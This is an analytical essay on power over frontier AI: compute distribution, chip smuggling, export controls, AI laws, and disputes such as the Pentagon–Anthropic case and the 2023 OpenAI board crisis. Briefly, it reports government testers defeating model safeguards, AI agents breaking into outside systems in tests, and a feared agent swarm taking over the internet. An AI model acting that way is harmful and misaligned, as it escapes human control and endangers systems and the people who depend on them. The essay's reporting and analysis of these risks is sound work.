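The small figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, led the top Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, gives this as 2.7 percent, following Stanford's AI Index. The percentage doesn't mean much, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. A gap of d points means that the stronger model should win a fraction

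1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the comparisons. For 39 points that is 56 percent. In May 2023 the gap was over 300 points, which corresponds to at least 85 percent. So American models went from winning nearly every time to winning slightly more than half the time. But the voters mostly ask everyday questions, and two models can write equally pleasant answers when only one of them can break into a computer network.

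Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put the American lead at about 6.5 months using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. This agrees with Epoch AI's separate estimate that the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity, which is Chinese, trails the best closed models by 6 to 7 months. British and American government testers also found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was well behind the newest American models in cyber ability.

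For dangerous capabilities, the lag in months is the more useful of the two measures. It estimates the time between when an American laboratory discovers that a model can do something harmful and when a Chinese model will likely be able to do it too.

### How Chinese laboratories stayed close

A six-month lag is shorter than one might expect for a country with 5 percent of the compute. People have offered several explanations, most of which are compatible with each other.

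Efficiency is one explanation for why Chinese laboratories remain close to American ones despite export controls. DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, matched early 2023's GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost. Some commentators concluded that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to innovate. IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, companies would be selling their chips and universities would be producing the breakthroughs. IAPS's argument seems right. A tenfold fall over about 21 months means that costs halved roughly every six months, and developers with more chips can use the same techniques to train larger models. Efficiency explains why Chinese laboratories can do so much with their chips, but not why American laboratories, with access to many of the same ideas, aren't further ahead.

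Epoch AI estimated in two ways how much AI computing power has been smuggled into China. The first started with court cases and investigative reports, which described diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI scaled this figure up for undetected cases and down for false or exaggerated ones, which gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of illegal-market vendors in China by the likely sales of each, which gave a median of 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because the detection rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Customs data may also point to smuggling. Over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

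This complicates the claim that chips are detectable. Sastry and colleagues were thinking mostly of big data centres, which are much harder to hide than a crate of servers. Epoch AI could estimate, for example, that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Renting is even simpler and was mostly legal until November 2026. ChinaTalk now estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's compute, but a third of the compute that laboratories could use to train the most advanced models, because the rented chips are in bigger clusters. That third is roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that four Chinese laboratories had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

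Chips made in China matter less so far. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 to Nvidia's 5.9 million, and Huawei's are slower. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei also relied on foreign parts that it had stockpiled or smuggled, including memory from South Korea. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could remain at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

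In distillation, a laboratory sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It gets some of the results of an expensive training run without paying for the run. The Institute for Progress estimates that American laboratories use about 16 times as much training compute as Chinese ones, which should put them 13 months ahead, and that distillation closes about half of that gap.

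That estimate leans heavily on the 16. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so the institute's figures imply that each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. If Chinese laboratories secretly had twice as much training compute as it assumed, the ratio would be 8, the expected lead would be just under 10 months, and distillation would have to explain only about 3 months of catching up instead of 6.5. The more smuggled and rented chips there are, the less distillation matters. Nobody can separate the two well until somebody knows how many chips there are. (Heffernan also reports accusations that Moonshot used both distillation and restricted chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called them entirely unfounded.)

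The difference affects who has power over the gap. Export officials can restrict chip exports, but the companies that sell access to American models are better placed to stop distillation, because they can watch for suspicious accounts and close them.

In November 2026 BIS restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power. The rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if the operator later changes who uses them. As written, it doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems". ByteDance runs a very large one and is probably the main customer of the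 biggest operator in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of the known rented chips are.

ChinaTalk's modeling suggests that every 10% of rented compute that the rule actually blocks would delay China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so blocking half would delay it by five or six months. China's AI models would probably be delayed less, since distillation would continue.

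The United States has shown that it can affect when Chinese laboratories reach a given level of capability. There is no sign that it has affected which safeguards they build in or whether they publish their models' weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and published its weights soon after.

### Machines from the Netherlands, chips from Taiwan

The controls work as well as they do because of two companies outside the United States. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, including Nvidia's and Google's. It needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns on these chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make them. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands has much AI compute, but on paper either could do more to stop frontier AI than almost any state that has a lot of it.

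The Dutch government has mostly used its control over ASML's exports when Washington asked. In 2018 it gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to China. American officials objected for months and showed the Dutch prime minister intelligence about the risks, and the government let the licence lapse. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. In 2023 the Netherlands extended its controls to some older machines, again after American pressure. It has moved more slowly than Washington wanted. When the United States unilaterally claimed authority over two more models, the Dutch government eventually took back the licensing of those machines.

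A sale of ASML's machines to China can be treated as something that needs every party's permission. The Dutch government can refuse it, and so can the US government, because the machines contain American parts, including a light source from a factory in San Diego, and American rules cover some foreign goods made with American technology. Neither government can make the sale happen alone, just as no developer could bring about a pause alone under the unanimity rule. American pressure led the Dutch government to refuse sales it would otherwise have allowed. The Dutch government has never tried to block a delivery that the US government wanted, such as a machine for a factory making chips for American laboratories, so its power to do so is untested.

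In Taiwan, the United States has often dealt directly with TSMC. In 2020 it barred foreign chipmakers that used American equipment from supplying Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, then its second-largest customer. The November 2026 rule worked similarly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips whose designers BIS has not approved. The Financial Times, as cited by ChinaTalk, reported that TSMC and South Korea's Samsung then began to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi.

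Even TSMC doesn't fully control where its chips end up. Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025 contained processor dies made by TSMC, which had for years been forbidden to supply Huawei. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* cites a Reuters report that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more over the dies.

Taiwan has tried to use the chokepoint for its own purposes at least once. In September 2025, it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its office there, then suspended them two days later. Cutting off the United States would put at risk Taiwan's main source of weapons and TSMC's most important customers. Taiwan could stop American AI development for a while but has almost no reason to, which is why Kim and colleagues were right to list the cost of using power separately from its degree.

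A war or blockade could close the chokepoint even if no one in Taipei chose to. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, so a closure would not obviously help China catch up.

China also has a chokepoint in rare earths, the metals used in magnets and in much of the equipment for making chips. It announced sweeping export controls on them in October 2025. Within weeks, the United States agreed to suspend for one year a new rule that extended its trade blacklists to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A table of compute by country would not have shown that China could win this concession.

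### Rules from places with few chips

A government can also influence AI with laws and inspectors. But *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that unless the state has some compute to fall back on, others can disregard its rules when they matter most, because whoever controls the chips and models can still withhold them.

An Italian case suggests that control over access to a market is sometimes enough for a state to influence an AI company. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. Four weeks later OpenAI restored the service with an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form for people who didn't want their data used in training. Italy had no compute that OpenAI needed. But the changes were easy for OpenAI to make, and the law was about privacy.

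The European Union's AI Act tries to govern risky models more directly. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to fine developers a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code on how to comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

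No frontier developer can be shown to have delayed training or added a safeguard because of the Act. Most signers of the code already had safety policies like those it describes. The clearest change in a developer's behaviour was Meta's decision in 2024 to withhold some versions of its Llama models from Europe, which it blamed on the unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main worry seems to have been privacy law, and it released the models elsewhere as planned. The Act may have had less visible effects, since companies rarely explain what they changed before a release.

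California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It uses two common measures of size, compute and revenue, to decide whom to regulate. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state. The law had a modest effect on Anthropic, which published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 that set out as legal commitments much of what it had been doing voluntarily. No change in a model's safeguards or release date can be traced to the law. It does make breaking a safety promise riskier, because what would once have been an embarrassment can now be an offence. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that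 OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied it.

The best evidence of influence over safeguards comes from the UK AI Security Institute, because developers credit its testing for specific changes they made. The institute can't fine or forbid anything, but developers let it test their models, often before release. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had found ways around ChatGPT Agent's protections against biological misuse, and that OpenAI had changed the product, its enforcement and its filters as a result. Anthropic reported that British and American government testers had found a universal method of defeating its safeguards, which was serious enough that it restructured them instead of fixing only that flaw.

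The companies might have found the same flaws later, so M is less than 1. They also have good reason to praise a tester whose approval helps them. Everything the institute did here made a product safer to release, which the developer already wanted. If the institute advised against releasing a model, it could rely only on persuasion and publicity. It can test open-weight models such as Kimi K3 without an invitation, but only after release, when a fix would not reach the copies already in circulation.

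### Hosting the chips

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argued in 2024 that states that host compute are likely to be better placed to impose their rules on AI systems. A host state can inspect a data center, tax it or cut off its electricity. Many governments have reached the same conclusion and are paying for domestic compute. The Center for European Policy Analysis puts the cost of European sovereignty in cloud computing and AI at close to $600 billion over ten years, according to GZERO Media.

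Malaysia shows that a country can host a lot of computing and gain little influence over AI. Three data centres in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The chips were designed in the United States and made in Taiwan, the tenants are probably Chinese, and since November a licensing office in Washington has decided whether those tenants can stay. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Until they do, the government may know less about the computing on its territory than researchers who study satellite images.

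Malaysia could shut the sites down at any time, which would force Chinese laboratories to find chips elsewhere. But that power would not give Malaysia any say in what a model trained there does, because the tenant can copy the parameters to another country in hours.

American companies sell "sovereign AI" packages to governments that want more control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that the packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI increase local control over infrastructure and data, but often change the form of a country's dependence without ending it. The host country still needs the next generation of chips, and usually someone else's model. In the Oxford data, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres run by their own large cloud companies, and the European centres still ran mostly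 on Nvidia's chips.

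## Disputes that showed who could decide

Much of the power that governments and companies have over AI is untested. The Dutch government has never tried to stop a delivery of chipmaking machines that the US government wanted to go ahead, and Malaysia has never shut down a Chinese tenant's data centre. Open disputes show more about who has power because each side has a reason to use whatever power it has.

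To learn about power from a dispute, a researcher needs to know what each side wanted, what happened, and what would have happened if one side had acted differently. The first two are often public, but alone they show only whether each side got what it wanted. Suppose an official asks a developer to do six months of testing before a release, and the developer does it. If the developer would have tested for five months anyway, the official got everything they asked for but added only one month of testing.

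This method also misses conflicts that never start because one side expects to lose. Suppose a government makes ten requests of a developer. The developer quietly complies with eight because it thinks resistance is hopeless, then resists the other two and wins one. A list of disputes would show one win each, although the government got its way nine times out of ten. Bachrach and Baratz made much the same objection to Dahl's research in New Haven. The method can also understate the developer's influence, since a government that expects a refusal may not ask.

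### The Pentagon and Claude's two exclusions

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. It signed similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on documents that The Intercept sued to obtain.

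Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons could kill without a person making the decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two prohibitions. It could not see what the military typed into Claude, or alter a model or switch it off after delivery.

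In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an equivalent clause in every Pentagon AI contract.

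Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the two threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to the military and essential to it.

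Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to switch. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two laws. Hegseth's under secretary, Emil Michael, was still negotiating on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed one of the designations. He sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

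Other developers were willing to take Anthropic's place. OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of the ban. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced deals to use technology from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services on its classified networks (Reuters, *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*, Oracle also signed, and the agreements cover "lawful operational use". At the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's portal for AI tools (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

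### Why did the government punish Anthropic?

Anthropic sued, and a judge had to answer a question very close to Dahl's. American law forbids the government to punish a company for its speech. Once Anthropic had shown that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the sanctions, the government had to show that it would have imposed them anyway, not just that it could have.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on 27 August that the government had not shown this. Anthropic's terms had contained the two exclusions for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and praised its work. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the disagreement reached the press. Lin concluded that the refusal alone would not have led to the sanctions. She struck down one of the two designations and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order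 to contractors. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges also noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested.

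ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. Both rulings can stand because the two courts applied different laws, and the Washington court held that a supply chain risk depends on what a company does, regardless of its motives. But the judges gave different accounts of why the government acted, even though Lin's record included sworn statements and months of private emails. Outsiders estimating M, the change in probability that an actor causes, usually have much less evidence.

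Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could cover any government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

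### Claude, other models and Anthropic's survival

Anthropic kept control of Claude's terms of use. The Pentagon could cancel contracts, but it did not get Anthropic to remove either exclusion. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which might have been more effective, but never used it, so its power to compel Anthropic remains untested.

The two sides disagree about what the dispute was over. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development. Lin treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had held out over only two uses.

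Anthropic had almost no control over what the military could do with other companies' models, but for a few months it had something like a chokepoint. In March, Manson and Eastland reported in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk* that until recently Anthropic had provided the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, and that Claude had become central to operations against Iran. Anthropic might have tried to use this dependence as leverage, but Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In November, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities.

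It is less clear whether the military can use other models for the two purposes that Anthropic excluded. OpenAI says it also rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, as well as automated high-risk decisions. Legal experts doubt that these commitments mean much without explicit exceptions in the contract, and Amodei, a competitor, dismissed OpenAI's contract as "80% safety theater". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

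If OpenAI's limits hold, the Pentagon punished one company for restrictions it accepted from another. If they don't, Anthropic's refusal may have delayed those uses by a few months, or not at all, because the public record doesn't show that the Pentagon had a definite plan to use Claude for either purpose.

The government had much more power over Anthropic's survival. Hegseth's order to contractors was a far more serious threat than the loss of the $200 million agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue run rate at the end of 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military, and they also supply Anthropic with compute and resell Claude. Taken literally, the order would have cut Anthropic off from most of its chips and from the cloud platforms that brought in almost half of its revenue. The Pentagon owned none of those chips,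 and its power came from its contracts with the companies that owned them.

The order never had that effect. Microsoft said it would keep working with Anthropic outside defence, as Thubron reported in *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*. The Justice Department told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lin suspended the order on 26 March. In May, SpaceX, which is also a military supplier, leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

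Anthropic had told the court that the full sanctions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest share listing on record, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The government may still have been able to cripple the company. When the government's lawyers cited Anthropic's rising valuation as evidence that the sanctions did little harm, Lin replied that her injunction had prevented the harm. Anthropic's revenue was also growing very fast, so the same sanctions would have been more dangerous a year earlier.

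The dispute may also affect companies that were not part of it. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief supporting Anthropic, in which 17 former officials argue that developers will avoid setting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. This is a prediction, and the officials gave no evidence that a developer had already backed down. If they are right, the next disagreement of this kind may never become public. Hegseth's remark about vendors who had never raised such concerns is also hard to interpret, because those vendors may have agreed with the Pentagon or may have expected to lose.

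### Nine hours in September

Only one developer was involved in the Pentagon dispute, but in September 2026 most of the leading developers publicly asked for a slowdown in AI development. On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should improve its models' capabilities more slowly. AI agents had recently broken into outside systems during tests, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of them might be able to take over the entire internet, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

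The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes Amodei as saying that developers should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators should confirm they have done so. He wasn't asking anyone to stop training. He thought another year or two before AI reached what he called "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk, provided developers used the time for safety work (Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*).

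Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work.

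According to the end-2025 estimates, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and SpaceXAI had 83.6 percent of the five leading laboratories' combined compute, enough to win a vote weighted by compute even with a two-thirds threshold. But there was no such vote, and endorsing a slower pace did not commit anyone to a date or a limit on capabilities. Anthropic committed to only the first part of Amodei's three-part plan, giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access.

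On 29 September, Trump rejected government limits on AI. He promised never to hold back the technology, which he expected to have a greater effect than the industrial revolution, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). He then had lunch with the industry's leaders at the White House, and some of them signed a one-page accord with him.

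The company signatories were Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists four measures for each company:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
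- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage that makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", which falls well short of setting a common pace.

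### What the signatories got

All five laboratories in the voting example had representatives among the signatories. The laboratories probably used a little less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Huang's company is the largest seller of AI chips. Anthropic and OpenAI alone had a combined revenue run rate of about $121 billion in September. With these resources, the companies obtained a meeting with the president and a voluntary document, but no law. None of the accord's four measures would slow anyone down.

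The accord added little to what Amodei and Altman had already promised on outside evaluation. It may have mattered more for Meta, which had refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code. Zuckerberg and Huang had played down fears of AI escaping control and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products. Zuckerberg now accepted external audits and called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). The accord will have had some effect on Meta's safeguards if the company follows through and would not have done so otherwise, but the only evidence so far is its signature.

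Zuckerberg and Huang came closer than Amodei to getting what they wanted, but that doesn't show they were more powerful. Trump already opposed restrictions, so they may just have been lucky, in Barry's sense. Trump also had his own reasons for the meeting, including public opposition to data centres and the midterm elections, so he might have held it even without Amodei's essay.

It is also unclear how much the chief executives wanted a slowdown. None of them needed Trump's permission to slow their own company. OpenAI withheld a model for safety reasons the day before the meeting, and Anthropic later delayed a training run of its own. Slowing down is much harder for a company when its competitors may not do the same, and The Business Times notes that antitrust officials might object to a coordinated slowdown. A binding rule would have slowed competitors too, and might have resolved the antitrust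 problem. But a company gives up very little by supporting a slower pace in principle, and some of the executives may have backed the idea partly because they didn't expect it to happen.

I think the most likely explanation is a mixture of weak commitment and lack of power over the president. The developers together had enough compute to make a slowdown effective if they had agreed on one, but this did not lead them to agree or persuade Trump to impose one. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord says it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", but those steps would be audits and controls rather than a slowdown.

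In February the US government threatened to force Anthropic to supply a model without restrictions, but it failed to get the company's two exclusions removed. In September, when several developers said they wanted to slow down, the president refused to limit them. The government clearly had ways to put pressure on AI companies, but it declined to use them to slow development.

### The OpenAI board, November 2023

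An older dispute shows how formal authority over a frontier developer can fail. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. From 2019 it raised money through a subsidiary that capped investors' profits, and the nonprofit's board controlled the whole organisation. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and was running OpenAI's models on its own chips, but it had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. By Monday Microsoft had offered both men jobs leading a new AI group and was ready to hire their colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the board resigned. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, signed it even though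 he had voted to dismiss Altman.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on with two new members.

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the staff work for his successor. The staff could move their work to Microsoft because it had chips, money and a licence to use OpenAI's technology. This is one of the few cases in which owning compute clearly helped determine a decision inside another organisation.

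The effect of Microsoft's offer on the result is harder to judge. Other companies would have hired OpenAI's researchers, and investors would probably have backed a new company under Altman. Many employees also stood to lose money, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The staff might have forced the board to back down even without Microsoft. But their threat to leave would have been weaker, because a new laboratory without Microsoft's chips and licence would have taken much longer to catch up.

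The dispute was over who should run the company, not whether to block a particular model. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in 2024 that Altman's dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Staff might have been more willing to support the board if it had delayed a release and explained the danger.

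Altman rejoined OpenAI's board in March 2024. At the end of that year, OpenAI proposed removing the business from the nonprofit's control, but it dropped this part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October, under a revised plan, the business became a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, initially held about 26 percent and Microsoft about 27 percent. The foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors, and the foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release.

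These powers are more explicit than those of the 2023 board, but the foundation would still have to keep the staff. Nearly all its directors also sat on the corporation's board at first, which made it unlikely that either board would overrule the other. A mass departure might be harder to organise now, though, because OpenAI uses so much compute that few companies could offer its researchers a similar amount while chips are so scarce.

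At Anthropic, the founders and employees together can formally overrule the trust that elects most of the directors, so they wouldn't need to threaten to leave.

### Who could replace whom

| Dispute | Resources held | Decision at stake | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2025–26 | Anthropic: Claude, briefly the only AI system in the classified cloud. Pentagon: contracts, legal powers and other suppliers | Whether the military could use Claude for all lawful purposes | Anthropic kept its exclusions and lost the military's business. The Pentagon turned to other models. Courts blocked the wider ban |
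| The call for a slowdown, September 2026 | Four laboratories: 83.6 percent of the leading five's compute. Trump: the power to support or refuse government limits | Whether developers would slow down together | A voluntary accord on controls and audits, with no common pace |
| OpenAI's board, November 2023 | Board: legal control of OpenAI. Staff: their skills. Microsoft: chips, money and a licence | Who would run OpenAI | Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left |

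In all three disputes, it mattered how easily each side could replace the other. The Pentagon had several other suppliers ready within months, and OpenAI's staff had another employer within a weekend. The developers who wanted a slowdown had no substitute for a government that could bind all their American competitors. Hegseth's order to contractors was much more dangerous to Anthropic than the loss of a $200 million agreement, because Anthropic could do without the Pentagon as a customer but not without Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

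## What changed when one developer slowed down or set an example

A developer can influence its rivals without a law, contract or vote if they copy what it does. Dario Amodei gives this as a main reason for Anthropic to exist, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls the idea a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt a safety technique that Anthropic publishes, and they have a reason to match a responsible practice if it makes people want to work at Anthropic. His test is whether the overall risk from AI is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. Dahl's definition of power requires the same kind of comparison, which is just as hard to make here because nobody can observe the AI industry without Anthropic.

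### Does the example have to come from the leader?

Amodei's most specific evidence comes from hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in that practice "almost without fail". This is an anecdote from someone with a strong motive to believe it, but it could be checked by comparing the dates of job offers and policy changes.

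Amodei thinks the leading company "can pull others upward with more force", but that setting an example still works to some extent from behind. People sometimes take the argument to be stronger than this, that a developer must be at the frontier to have any influence on how others behave. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

That concession is the main point of dispute. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's lead makes its rivals race on capabilities as well as on safety. If even the most careful developer's safety work is inadequate, as thezvi believes, the harm from the extra speed outweighs the benefit of the extra care. And if a company can set an example from second place, it doesn't need the lead. thezvi also suspects that some recruits name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would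 mislead other companies about what attracts staff.

A little evidence suggests that competition from Anthropic speeds up its rivals. OpenAI cut its prices and released stronger models after Anthropic overtook it in revenue, though it would have released better models eventually anyway. Anthropic has certainly sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). METR's researchers thought much of the increase came from using AI, so it isn't clear that rivalry contributed much.

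### Six weeks of pretraining

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model gets its basic abilities from a very large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph that gives two main reasons for the delay: to protect the model's parameters better against theft, and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour fits what people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

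The company had also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued.

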